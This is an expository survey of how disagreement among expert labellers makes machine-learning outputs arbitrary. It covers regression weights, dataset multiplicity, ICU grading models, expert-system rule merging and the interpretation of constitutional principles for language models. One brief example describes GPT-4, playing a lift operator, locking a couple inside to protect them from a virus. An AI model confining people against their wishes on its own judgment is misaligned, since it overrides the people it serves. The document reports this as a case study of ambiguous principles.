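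Missing information may connect the two results. The psychiatrists knew almost nothing about the people whose replies they were rating, and B explained that each rater had to picture the user: "I might imagine a different person than you do." If C routinely pictures an isolated user with no access to care, and A pictures one who already has a doctor, the missing details produce a systematic difference between their ratings. Adding those details to the prompts would show how much of the disagreement comes from imagining different users and how much from applying different standards.

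We can't separate lasting differences from passing ones in either dataset, because no physician in the HealthBench analysis and no psychiatrist in the other study rated the same case twice. In HealthBench, 94.1% of cases also had exactly two graders, so when they disagreed, we usually can't tell which physician's judgment was unusual. C's 332 identical scores make it very likely that C applied a stable standard on boundaries. For the other seven factors, and for most of the disagreement in HealthBench, we don't know how often the experts would have repeated their own answers.

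## How conflicting labels lead to arbitrary outputs

A disagreement between experts affects a patient or applicant only if it changes the system's output for that person. The output is arbitrary if labels from other, equally qualified experts would have led to a different one. A developer could test this by having other experts label the same training cases, retraining the system with the same method, and comparing the two systems' outputs on the same data about the person.

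The test applies to individual outputs. Some of a system's outputs may be arbitrary even if its overall accuracy barely depends on who labelled its data. An arbitrary output can still be correct, and if the whole profession shares a mistake, every qualified expert's labels can lead to the same wrong output. Arbitrary outputs are not necessarily random, since a finished system may give the same person the same answer every time.

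Researchers cannot recruit every qualified expert, so they approximate the test. Some calculate how much a prediction could change if certain labels were different, and others train a separate model on each expert's labels.

### A prediction as a weighted sum of labels

The calculation is easiest for linear regression, which fits the straight line with the smallest total squared error. Its prediction for a new case is a weighted sum of the training labels:

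prediction = z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + zₙyₙ

Each y is the label of one training case, and each z is that case's weight. When the model has a single input x, the weights are

zᵢ = 1/n + (x − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄) / S

where x is the new case's value, x̄ is the average of the training cases' values, and S is the sum of their squared distances from that average. The labels don't appear in this formula. The cases alone determine how much each label counts, and the experts influence the prediction only through y.

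Suppose four training cases have x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, where x might be the width of a lesion in centimetres and a label of 1 might mean "refer to a specialist". One expert labels the cases 0, 0, 1, 1 and another labels them 0, 1, 1, 1. The average x is 2.5 and S is 5. For a new lesion 2.3 cm wide, the weight of the first case is 1/4 + (−0.2)(−1.5)/5 = 0.31, and the other weights are calculated the same way.

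| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 | Score at 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.19 | |
| Expert A's labels | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Expert B's labels | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the model trained on A's labels would not refer the patient, but the one trained on B's would. The two scores differ by 0.27, which is the weight of the one label the experts disagree about.

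A's line, 0.4x − 0.5, reaches the cut-off of 0.5 at 2.5 cm, and B's line, 0.3x, reaches it at 1.67 cm. The two models give opposite answers for every new lesion between those widths and agree on every lesion outside them. A disputed label therefore changes an output only if it has enough weight to move the score across the cut-off. Training on both experts' labels gives the patient a score of 0.555, halfway between the two models' scores. That is above the cut-off, so the patient gets B's answer even though the two experts counted equally.

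### The range of plausible datasets

Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, extend this reasoning to every label that might be wrong. They consider every plausible alternative to a dataset, meaning every version the developers might have collected if they could have corrected its unknown errors. Training on each alternative gives a range of models, and so a range of predictions for any new case. They call this range *dataset multiplicity*. A yes-or-no prediction is robust if no alternative reverses it, and a numerical one is robust if no alternative changes it by more than a chosen amount.

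For label errors, the analyst has to specify three things: how many labels may be wrong (k), how far each may change, and which cases are open to change. Trying every combination would take far too long, but a weighted sum offers a shortcut, because each change adds its own amount to the prediction whatever happens to the other labels. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Multiply each open case's weight by the allowed label change that raises the prediction most.
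2. Apply the k largest of these increases.
3. Repeat both steps to find the largest possible decrease.
4. Check whether either result crosses the cut-off. If neither does, no combination of k changes can.

If any one of A's labels in the lesion example may be wrong, the answer for the 2.3 cm lesion isn't robust. Changing the label at x = 1 would raise its score the most, from 0.42 to 0.73. The answer for a new 1 cm lesion isn't robust either, because the same change would raise its score from −0.1 to 0.6. But both experts gave the lesion at x = 1 a label of 0. If only the disputed label at x = 2 may change, the score for the new 1 cm lesion rises only to 0.3, so its answer is robust.

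Meyer and colleagues applied the method to three datasets, whose labels show whether residents of Wisconsin earned more than $50,000, whether lenders approved a mortgage, and whether a handwritten digit was a 1 or a 7. The table gives the share of new cases whose answer could flip.

| Labels that may be wrong | Income | Mortgages | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.9% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.25% | 18.6% | 11.9% | 3.7% |
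| 1% | 49.3% | 38.7% | 15.6% |
| 2% | 76.7% | 66.3% | 39.2% |
| 5% | 98.3% | 99.6% | 86.9% |

These are worst-case figures. The algorithm picks a different 1% of labels for each person, choosing those that would do most to change the prediction for that person. No single corrected dataset would reverse half of the income predictions at once.

The results also depend on which labels the analyst considers doubtful. If any 12% of the income labels may be wrong, no prediction is robust, but if the only possible errors are white people wrongly labelled as high earners, more than 60% of predictions are robust at the same rate. In four of the five US states that Meyer and colleagues compared, predictions for women were less robust than those for men, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points. A stronger penalty on large coefficients made predictions more robust but less accurate.

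The method is less informative at the rates of disagreement common among experts. HealthBench's physicians differed on about 22% of cases, and a worst-case analysis at that rate would probably count almost every output as fragile. Such an analysis assumes that the disagreements fall on exactly the labels that matter most to one patient, but experts don't choose their disagreements that way. Measuring how much their disagreements change a system's outputs requires training models on their actual labels.

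### Eleven consultants, eleven models

Sylolypavan and colleagues ran such an experiment with 11 intensive-care consultants at the Queen Elizabeth University Hospital in Glasgow. Each consultant graded the same 60 hourly patient records from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). Each record listed the patient's doses of adrenaline and noradrenaline, the oxygen concentration they were breathing, and their blood oxygen saturation, mean arterial pressure and heart rate. The team then trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) on each consultant's grades. The 11 models used the same records and the same type of algorithm, and differed mainly in whose grades they were trained on.

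The team ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from Bern University Hospital in Switzerland. Half came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died there. Cohen's kappa between pairs of models ranged from −0.01 to 0.48 and averaged 0.255. So for many of the Bern patients, the grade depended on which Glasgow consultant had labelled the training records.

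Agreement was lower for patients who were discharged (Fleiss' kappa 0.174) than for those who died (0.267). It was also lower for discharged patients in a second experiment, which used simpler models and five hourly readings for each of 1,064 patients. Sylolypavan and colleagues suggest that clinicians agree more about who is dying than about who can be discharged. They add that the consultants gave few E grades, which limits the conclusions that can be drawn about the deaths.

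The models relied on different measurements. In consultant C4's model, noradrenaline was the most important for assigning an A. In C2's it was the oxygen concentration, and in C10's the two were closer in importance. The consultants also used the scale differently. Of the 60 records, C2 gave two a C and six an E, while C8 gave 22 a C and one an E. These differences carried over to the models' ratings of the Bern patients, where C2's model assigned an E to 11.2% of records and C8's to 1.5%.

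The study measured each consultant's *learnability*, which is how well a model trained on some of a consultant's labels reproduces the rest. Scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.77, and C2 and C8 were among the highest. Yet their models agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.27. The two consultants therefore seem to have disagreed systematically, each applying a fairly consistent standard, rather than through carelessness.

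The team also combined the consultants' labels by majority vote. A model trained on the vote of all 11 consultants had an F1 score of 0.254 on the Bern records, while one trained on the vote of only those with a learnability above 0.7 scored 0.438, better than almost all the individual models. Sylolypavan and colleagues recommend checking learnability before taking any vote.

Both scores are poor. The version of F1 used here equals the share of records a model classified correctly, with A as the correct grade for every discharged patient and E for every patient who died. Answering A for everyone would have scored 0.5. Grades of B, C and D always counted as wrong, so the scoring favoured models that used the ends of the scale. The models for C2 and C4, two of the most learnable consultants, also identified the most discharged patients correctly. The selective vote may have done better partly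 because these consultants gave A more readily, not only because they were consistent. Learnability also does not guarantee quality, because a consultant who graded every patient C would be perfectly learnable.

The experiment has other limits. Sixty records are very few for training, and the task in Bern (predicting discharge or death) differed from the task in Glasgow (grading severity). With so little data, two forests trained on the same consultant's labels might also disagree. Comparing forests trained on the same labels would show how much of the low kappa comes from the training process and how much from the consultants. Switching to decision trees or two other common methods made little difference to the results.

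The evidence on whether there is a "super expert" whose labels should override the others' is weaker still. The consultants were anonymous, so the team didn't know who was senior and instead compared each model's learnability with its performance in Bern. It found a correlation of 0.51 and concluded that there may not always be a super expert. But learnability is a poor stand-in for seniority, and a correlation based on 11 points is very imprecise. In the second experiment, the correlation was 0.64 with one set of cut-offs and −0.51 with another.

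### How a model can beat its teachers

There is a serious argument that training removes much of the experts' disagreement instead of passing it on, because a model that learns what experts usually do doesn't copy the mistakes they make on bad days.

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) studied 29 clinical psychologists who had used personality-test profiles to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, he fitted a linear formula that predicted their ratings from the 11 test scales. The formulas never used the patients' real diagnoses, yet 25 of the 29 (86%) matched those diagnoses better than the psychologists they were modeled on. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of comparisons.

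The gain has a simple algebraic explanation. If accuracy means the correlation with the true diagnosis, then

accuracy of the formula = G × Rₑ

accuracy of the psychologist = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + N

Rₑ is the accuracy of the best possible linear formula, and G is how closely the psychologist's formula resembles it. Rₛ is how closely the psychologist's ratings follow the psychologist's formula. N is any accuracy the psychologist gains from patterns that a linear formula can't capture. For the average psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46 and Rₛ was 0.77. The accuracy of the psychologist's formula was therefore 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. Inconsistency reduced the psychologist's accuracy to 0.31 × 0.77 = 0.24, and non-linear patterns added only about 0.05, bringing the total close to the measured accuracy of 0.28.

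Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked even better, with an accuracy of 0.35. A formula fitted to those averages reached only 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the random error.

Generative models can average many people's behaviour without anyone telling them to. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language-model-style networks on records of online chess games. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, and another only on games by players rated up to 1,300. Both played at a level of about 1,500.

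The benefit depended on how the network chose its moves. A network trained on many players learns how often they choose each move in a given position. If it picks moves with those same frequencies, it also reproduces their blunders, and the team proved that, under its assumptions, such a model can't beat the best of those players. But if developers set a parameter called the *temperature* very low, the network almost always picks the most likely move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players. The benefit came mainly from large improvements in a few positions where many individual players would have blundered in different ways.

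The same mechanism could apply to the sleep epoch that seven of twelve experts labelled N2. A model that had learned the split exactly would answer N2 58% of the time at a normal temperature. At a low temperature it would almost always answer N2, so the outcome would no longer depend on which expert happened to score the epoch. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) calls this *skill denoising* and says it requires the experts' errors to be independent. It also describes *skill selection*, in which a model learns each kind of case from the specialists who know it best.

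### Where averaging fails

Averaging cancels random disagreement but not systematic disagreement, and linear regression shows why. If independent slips give each label a random error with standard deviation σ, the resulting error in the prediction has standard deviation

σ × √(z₁² + z₂² + … + zₙ²)

For the four lesions and the new case at 2.3 cm, this is 0.51σ. With 100 cases at each width instead of one, it falls to 0.05σ. But if an expert scores every case higher than a colleague by a constant c, the prediction rises by exactly c however many cases the expert labels, because the weights always add up to 1. Collecting more labels from the same people therefore reduces the effect of random disagreement but not of systematic disagreement like this.

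For example, a reward model trained on the average of the three psychiatrists' ratings of AI responses for boundaries and disclaimers would learn a typical score of about 3.16. Replacing A with a second psychiatrist as strict as C would have lowered that score to about 2.60. Having the same three people rate more responses would make each psychiatrist's average more precise but would not bring the three averages closer together.

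Recruiting more experts helps, but slowly when opinion is almost evenly divided. Suppose 55% of a profession would consistently call a borderline pattern positive and 45% would consistently call it negative. With one randomly chosen expert, the label is negative 45% of the time. With a majority vote of 11 experts, it is still negative 37% of the time, and with 101 experts, about 16% of the time. A given panel votes the same way on every case with the pattern, so the model learns the panel's answer as a firm rule. A separate section covers methods for combining labels, including better ones than a simple vote.

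A large panel can also agree on a mistake. Goldberg quotes a warning by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of those judges will reproduce it. Consistent with this warning, the averaged ratings of the psychologists in Goldberg's study reached an accuracy of 0.35, while a simple sum and difference of five test scales reached 0.44. An error that all experts share makes an output wrong but not arbitrary, because other experts would have led to the same answer.

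The chess experiment shows the same limit. A third network, trained on players rated up to 1,500, failed to surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in those players' moves. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 may be like a 1,500 player who makes random errors, but that more than random errors separates a 1,500 player from a 2,000 player. The stronger group lacked knowledge, which a vote can't supply when most of the voters don't have it.

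Chess also has an agreed measure of a good move, because all the players want to win. Many expert tasks lack such a measure. When psychiatrists disagree about whether a response must disclose that it comes from an AI, for example, they have no agreed way to tell which of them is wrong. Varied opinions help a model only when the people who hold them share a goal and make different errors.

How much averaging helps therefore depends on the task. The pathologists often failed to repeat their own diagnosis of atypia, so their diagnoses evidently contained a lot of random variation that averaging could remove. The disagreement among the Glasgow consultants seems less random, at least in the case of C2 and C8, and the plain vote of all 11 did poorly.

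### Equally accurate models that disagree

Outputs can also vary when the labels stay the same. *Predictive multiplicity* means that equally accurate models give different answers for the same case. It can arise from technical choices, such as the random numbers used to start training, so it is a separate source of variation from expert disagreement. But the consequences for a patient are similar, and researchers who study one source can easily miss the other.

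In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) measured how arbitrary predictions were for five kinds of medical images, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasounds and photographs of blood cells. For each of 20 combinations of dataset and network design, they trained 50 models that differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. Further experiments on model size brought the total to 1,500 models.

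Within a combination, the models' accuracy differed by up to 16%, but the team's main statistical test rarely detected a difference between them. The breast-ultrasound test set, for example, had only 156 images, so even large gaps could be due to chance. Good results on one test set also did not reliably predict good results on another. A hospital that picks the model with the best validation score is therefore often making an arbitrary choice.

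At least one of the 50 models disagreed with the others on anywhere from 1.2% of blood cell images to 50% of breast ultrasounds, depending on the network. The ultrasound task had only 546 training images, and the measure counts an image as unstable even if 49 of the 50 models agree on it. Larger networks reduced the instability where they also improved accuracy, but otherwise made little difference.

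Lockfisch and colleagues recommend running several models, giving an automatic answer only when all of them agree, and sending the remaining cases to a doctor. This usually made the automatic answers more stable and more accurate, but it left some patients without one. On the chest X-rays, however, the models still agreed on the wrong answer for some images.

All 50 models in each group had learned from the same labels. If those labels reflect one radiologist's unusual cut-off, the models will tend to agree with one another and with that radiologist. In the example of the four lesions, none of fifty models trained on A's labels would refer the 2.3 cm lesion, although B's labels lead to the opposite answer. Agreement among models trained on one set of labels is therefore no evidence that an output would stay the same if different experts had supplied the labels.

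The results are less alarming in criminal justice. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. They built 78 alternative scoring systems with similar accuracy and similar error rates across demographic groups, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Although the systems gave quite different weights to factors such as education, two systems chosen at random gave the same person the same prediction 91% of the time.

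About 30% of people nevertheless received a different prediction from at least one of the 78 systems. Both figures can be true because a person counts toward the 30% even if only one system differs from the rest, in which case 97% of the pairs of systems still give that person the same prediction. Most people in the 30% had scores close to the threshold between the two predictions.

Earlier research often found much more disagreement among models, including in data from COMPAS, a risk tool used in the United States. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may explain part of the difference. They limited the gaps in error rates between groups and allowed only systems in which worse indicators never lower the risk score, which leaves fewer ways for models to differ. The labels may also have contributed, because the team translated the legal definition of reoffending into an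 algorithm instead of asking experts to judge each case. They refined the algorithm until its labels matched those of specialists in sentence enforcement. RisCanvi's figures therefore show the variation that remains when the labels come from one agreed rule.

When the systems disagree about a person, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest risk score any of them gives. Compared with a single scoring system built without the fairness search, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly predicted to reoffend from 43.0% to 27.8%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0% to 31.1%. The policy gives everyone the benefit of the doubt, but the result still depends on which 78 systems are in the pool.

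### Whether arbitrary scores change human decisions

In many fields, a professional sees the system's output before deciding. Arbitrary differences between scores may do little harm if professionals disregard them. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether professionals do so in a real admissions cycle at a highly selective US university.

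The team trained two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant, using its past admission decisions as labels. One model learned from one year of decisions and the other from two. The models had similar accuracy and almost identical average scores, but they placed 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the 1-to-10 scale that admissions officers saw. For each applicant, the team chose at random which model's score to display, and the officers didn't know which they were seeing.

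Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points. Random variation could easily produce a difference that size (p = 0.21). Larger gaps between the two scores didn't consistently lead to larger effects, though they should have if the officers had been relying heavily on the score they saw.

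Lee and colleagues conclude that which score the officers saw had little effect on their decisions. Their data rule out an average effect much larger than one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted when the officers saw the lower score, so an increase of one percentage point would mean roughly a quarter more admissions. The experiment rules out a large effect on the typical applicant, who had little chance anyway, but not a meaningful effect on the few who were close to admission. However, a separate analysis of applicants with a 9 or 10 from either model also found no effect.

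The experiment can't show whether the officers gave the score little weight or used it but ignored modest differences. Lee and colleagues treat the scores as meaningful inputs because applicants with higher scores were admitted more often. That pattern would appear even if no officer looked at the scores, since strong applications earn both high scores and offers.

The setting also made it easy to disregard the score. The university presented it as a rough guide to where officers should focus, and never used it as a threshold. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters to read. The results may differ where the output has more authority. Lee and colleagues cite a study of felony sentencing in Virginia in which higher risk scores led to longer sentences, although judges often departed from the tool. They also cite a trial of a pretrial risk tool that had little overall effect on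 judges. When a system acts without human review, all of its arbitrary outputs take effect.

Human review can also replace one source of arbitrariness with another. If admissions officers disregard the score, the decision no longer depends on which model the university chose, but it may depend more on which officer reads the file. The experiment measured the influence of the score and not the differences between officers, so it can't show whether the final decisions were less arbitrary than the scores. The section on law discusses whether applicants have a moral or legal complaint about either kind of arbitrariness.

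## Disagreement in rules, principles and rubrics

A label records what an expert concluded about a case, but not why. Rules, principles and rubrics state what a conclusion should depend on, so experts who disagree can compare their reasons. Written standards can also make a system more consistent, since a program that applies fixed if-then rules always gives the same answer to the same case. But experts can still disagree about which standards to write, how to interpret their wording, and whether a case meets them.

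### Same words, different concepts

The problem is older than machine learning from labels. An *expert system* is a program that reasons from if-then rules, which developers usually write after interviewing a specialist. Developers who interview several specialists may find that they use the same word to mean different things. Shaw and Gaines, in *Comparing Conceptual Structures*, distinguish four cases. Three of the examples below come from their work with geographers who specialised in mapping techniques, and the fourth comes from mathematics.

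| | Same concept | Different concepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Same term** | Consensus: two geographers use "interval data" and "nominal data" alike | Conflict: they disagree on whether a technique "requires a model" because they mean different things by "model" |
| **Different terms** | Correspondence: one writes "low level data" where the other writes "nominal data" | Contrast: one mathematician proves a theorem with algebra and another proves it with geometry |

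To find these cases, the experts first agree on a list of items, such as mapping techniques. Each expert then invents scales for describing the items and rates every item on them. Finally, the experts exchange scales, and each rates the items on the other's scales without seeing the original ratings. A program calculates how well the two sets of ratings match:

match = 1 − (sum of the differences) / (largest possible sum)

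In one comparison, two geographers rated 11 techniques from 1 to 5 on each scale, so their ratings on a scale could differ by at most 44 points in total (11 × 4). On the scale from interval to nominal data, they differed by 4 points, a match of 91%. On the scale for whether a technique requires a model, they differed by 23 points, a match of 48%. Shaw and Gaines count a match above 80% as consensus and one below 70% as conflict.

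The dispute over "model" would be hard to spot in a rule set. Both geographers could approve a rule that begins "if the technique requires a model", but one would apply it to probability mapping and the other would not.

A high match between two scales can suggest that they mean the same thing, but does not prove it. One geographer's scale for mathematical complexity matched the other's scale for computing load at 82%, but complexity and computing load are different concepts that tend to occur together. A match can also change between comparisons, as it did for the scale for whether a technique "honours" the data points, which matched at only 50% in the exchange but at 86% in another comparison. Shaw and Gaines suggest that the figures differ because the geographers had discussed the first set of ratings before they produced the second.

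### Merging two experts' rules

Trice and Davis (1989), in *Consensus Knowledge Acquisition*, describe CARTER, a program that helps two experts merge their rule sets. Developers at the time usually relied on a single expert, gave one expert the final word, or left the experts to reach agreement without help. Trice and Davis thought it premature to combine experts' answers, such as by a vote, before comparing the reasoning behind them. Two experts may give different answers only because they use different words or make different assumptions, which a vote would not reveal.

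CARTER starts with two finished rule sets and looks for four kinds of discrepancy. Trice and Davis illustrate them with two imaginary wine experts, Kevin and Mary, whose rules choose a wine to go with dinner:

1. *Different outcomes.* One expert recommends a grape, and the other recommends a grape and a vintage.
2. *Different vocabulary.* One describes a wine's "body", and the other describes its "robustness".
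3. *Different patterns of inference.* One chooses the wine by whether the meal is spicy or bland, and the other by whether the main dish is meat or fish.
4. *Different rules.* Both reason from the main dish to the colour of the wine, but one pairs turkey with white and the other pairs it with rosé.

CARTER compares rule sets by working backwards from the final recommendation, because experts can't usefully discuss the details of their rules if the rules are meant to reach different kinds of conclusion. This order also makes the comparison easier to compute, since two rule sets on the same subject probably have similar goals.

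In the example, Kevin's rules end with a wine region and Mary's end with a wine name. CARTER first checks whether these are the same concept under different labels by comparing the labels, the possible values, and the concepts each is inferred from, and finds no match. It then checks whether either expert's final answer resembles an intermediate step in the other's rules, and finds that Mary's "wine name" closely resembles Kevin's "wine grape". The two share eight values, including Chablis and Riesling, and both depend on the wine's colour, sweetness and body. CARTER infers that Kevin's rules contain an extra step, from grape to region.

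CARTER offers two repairs. Mary can write rules for choosing a region, or Kevin can delete his. The experts choose deletion and rename the shared concept "wine type". CARTER then looks for values that might be the same wine under two names. It suggests pinot gris and Soave, because Kevin's rules recommend pinot gris for a dry white and Mary's recommend Soave. The experts reject the suggestion because these are different wines.

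CARTER next handles the conflicting rules for turkey. The experts have already agreed on their vocabulary, so CARTER rules out a misunderstanding about "white" or "rosé". It offers to keep both rules, in case each expert forgot one, but they decline. CARTER then prompts them to look for a condition that both left out. They realise that Kevin was imagining turkey without sauce and Mary turkey with a sweet sauce. Once each rule mentions the sauce, the two no longer conflict, and both go into a third, agreed rule set. CARTER repeats the comparison until the experts' rules match or it can find no further agreement.

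Trice and Davis group the repairs into four types. In *negation*, one expert convinces the other that a judgement is wrong. In *incorporation*, one expert adds something that the other already has, or the other removes it, as Kevin did with his regions. In *compromise*, both experts change something, such as a name. In *elaboration*, both add something that neither had, such as the sauce.

Elaboration is the most useful of these for understanding disagreement between experts. Kevin and Mary seemed to have different tastes but were thinking of different meals. A vote between white and rosé would have produced a rule that was wrong for one of the meals. The psychiatrists who rated AI responses may similarly have pictured different users.

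The repair also creates more work. If the rules cover ten main dishes and four sauces, the experts now have to consider 40 combinations instead of ten, and they may disagree about some of them. Deleting the regions ends the disagreement, but only by making the system's advice less specific.

The example was designed to illustrate the method, so it can't show how often real disagreements are misunderstandings. Trice and Davis assume that the experts share a basic outlook, have equal influence and have no conflicting interests. They also acknowledge that an agreed rule set may perform worse than either of the original sets. If Kevin and Mary had both imagined the same sauce and still disagreed, CARTER would have had no further repair to suggest. Trice and Davis propose adding formal argument or averaging for such cases.

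### Doctors who contradict their own rules

CARTER compares one expert's rules with another's, while a later system, INSIGHT, compares an expert's rules with that expert's own labels. *Detecting and resolving inconsistencies between domain experts’ different perspectives on (classification) tasks* (Sleeman, Moss and colleagues, 2012) tested INSIGHT with three intensive-care physicians, who graded hourly patient records on the same A-to-E scale that the 11 Glasgow consultants used.

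One of the physicians describes the process in his doctoral thesis, *The Development and Application of Novel Intelligent Scoring Systems in Critical Illness* (Sim, 2015). He graded thousands of records and wrote rules that assigned grades to ranges of the patients' measurements. A program applied the rules to further records, which he also graded. A confusion matrix showed where the two sets of grades differed, and for each mismatch he changed either his grade or the rule. Two colleagues then repeated the process, starting from his rules.

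Each physician reached about 97% agreement between his labels and his rules. The three then produced a common rule set and revised their labels against it, again reaching about 97% agreement. Because the physicians could change both the rules and the labels, these figures show only that they could make the two consistent. The figures do not measure how well the rules would predict the physicians' grades for new patients.

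In a later paper, *Resolving Differences of Opinion between Medical Experts*, Sleeman, Kostadinov and colleagues report that all three physicians approved the common rule set, and that it fitted their labels better than the individual rule sets had. But it still contradicted some of those labels. This experience led the group to develop IS-DELPHI, a tool that lets pairs of experts discuss the cases they label differently.

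So an expert can approve a rule without following it in every case. Suppose all three physicians accept that a patient on a high dose of noradrenaline should get an E. One of them sees a patient on that dose who is recovering quickly and writes D. The D may be a slip, or it may reveal an exception that nobody thought of when writing the rule. It could also mean the physician never fully agreed with the rule and accepted it as a compromise. The mismatch looks the same whichever explanation is right, so someone has to ask the physician.

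In *Investigating the disagreement between clinicians ratings of patients in ICUs* (2013), Sleeman, Kostadinov and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each physician's labels. They found evidence of lasting differences, because the physicians' models were distinctly different, and of slips, because each physician occasionally departed from his own model. They concluded that INSIGHT was particularly effective at removing some of the inconsistencies and biases of individual clinicians.

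Removing inconsistency doesn't necessarily make the outputs less arbitrary. The finished rules will always give the same patient the same grade, but that grade may depend on who wrote the first draft of the rules. Sim's two colleagues edited his rules instead of writing their own, and people who edit a draft tend to keep most of it. If one of the colleagues had gone first, the three might have approved a different rule set, though nobody tested this.

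Sim tested the finished score with ten other clinicians. He showed them pairs of records from consecutive hours and asked whether the patient was getting better or worse. They agreed with the score on 92.9% of two-grade changes and 90.9% of one-grade changes, where guessing would give 50%. This is good evidence that the rules capture the direction of change, but much weaker evidence that the grades are right, because a strict doctor and a lenient one can agree on every change and still give every patient different grades. The Glasgow consultants used the scale very differently from one another, which suggests that such differences matter.

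### Principles for language models

Expert systems apply rules to defined inputs, such as a dose or a type of sauce. Developers of language models write principles in ordinary language, and the model has to interpret them. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the work of judges, who must apply general laws to cases that legislators didn't foresee.

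In Constitutional AI, the model interprets the principles at two points in training. First, it criticises a draft answer under a randomly selected principle and then rewrites the draft. Later, it decides which of two answers better follows a randomly selected principle, and those decisions become the training signal. If the model reads a principle differently from one case to the next, the training signal is inconsistent.

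Some of the ambiguity arises when people write the principles. A request for the answer that is "less risky for humanity in the long run" is vague, and a principle that favours maximum helpfulness can conflict with one about safety. When principles conflict, the training example can depend on which one is drawn at random.

More ambiguity arises when a model applies a principle, even a fairly clear one. "Harm" might mean only physical injury, or it might include damage to someone's feelings or reputation. He et al. give an example in which GPT-4 played a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. When a couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus, GPT-4 locked them in the lift to protect them. Told later that some time had passed, it judged under the same law that confinement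 might now do more harm than good, and let them out.

#### Measuring ambiguity

To measure ambiguity, He and colleagues give the same principle and the same conversation to several interpreters, who each judge whether the answer complies. They calculate the *entropy* of the judgements, which for a yes-or-no judgement is

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of interpreters who judge that the answer complies. Entropy is 0 when all the interpreters agree and 1 when they split evenly. If one of twelve dissents, it is 0.41, and if four dissent, it is 0.92.

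The study reworded 56 principles from the published constitution of Anthropic's model Claude as rules. Five open-weight language models judged whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one about equality and one about desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85% of conversations. A developer who used a different model as the judge could therefore train a system to follow a different reading of the same constitution.

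#### Telling the judges how to read

One remedy is an *interpretive constraint*, an instruction on how to read the rule. The team adapted twelve of these from legal practice. One requires a narrow reading, close to the text, and another requires a broad reading that follows the rule's purpose. The other ten come from more specific conventions courts use to interpret statutes.

The five models judged 5,000 conversations under the five rules with the most disagreement, first without a constraint and then with each of the twelve constraints. For all five rules, disagreement was highest or close to highest without a constraint. How much the constraints helped depended on the rule. Many reduced disagreement over a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

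He and colleagues argue that allowing fewer ways of reading a rule can't increase entropy if the models follow their instructions. This is true if the remaining readings all lead to the same answer, but not in general. Suppose eleven readings lead to "complies" and one leads to "violates", which gives an entropy of 0.41. If a developer keeps only the dissenting reading and one of the others, the entropy rises to 1. Developers therefore have to measure the benefit of a constraint for each rule.

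#### Rewriting the rule

The other remedy changes the rule and leaves the interpreters free to differ. For this experiment, the team simulated twelve interpreters by giving one model each of the twelve constraints in turn. The simpler of two procedures works as follows:

1. Find conversations on which at least a third of the interpreters are in the minority.
2. Show three of them to a second model, which writes ten new versions of the rule.
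3. Have the interpreters apply each version to a separate set of difficult conversations, and keep the version with the lowest average entropy.
4. Repeat for up to ten rounds, stopping when the improvement falls below 0.01.

The second procedure uses reinforcement learning to train the model that rewrites the rules, rewarding agreement between the interpreters and penalising large changes to the wording. The table shows the best revision of each of the five rules the team chose for this experiment, with its average entropy on 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting.

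| Subject of the rule | Original wording | Revised wording | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture and cruelty | "discourage and oppose" | "not promote or condone" | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, family and property | "respect" | "not infringe upon" | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | "respect the right to" | contain nothing that "violates the right to" | 0.317 | 0.051 |
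| Threats to humanity | "minimize overall threats" | "prioritize actions that reduce" risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks | "minimize long-term risks" | "prioritize actions that reduce" such risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The average entropy of the five rules fell from 0.34 to 0.04, but the wording of the first three suggests that some of the drop came from requiring less. If a user asks a chatbot for a soup recipe, interpreters could easily disagree about whether the recipe "opposes" torture, but they would all agree that it doesn't promote torture. The revised rule is clearer because most ordinary answers satisfy it. It also no longer requires the chatbot to speak out against torture when the subject comes up.

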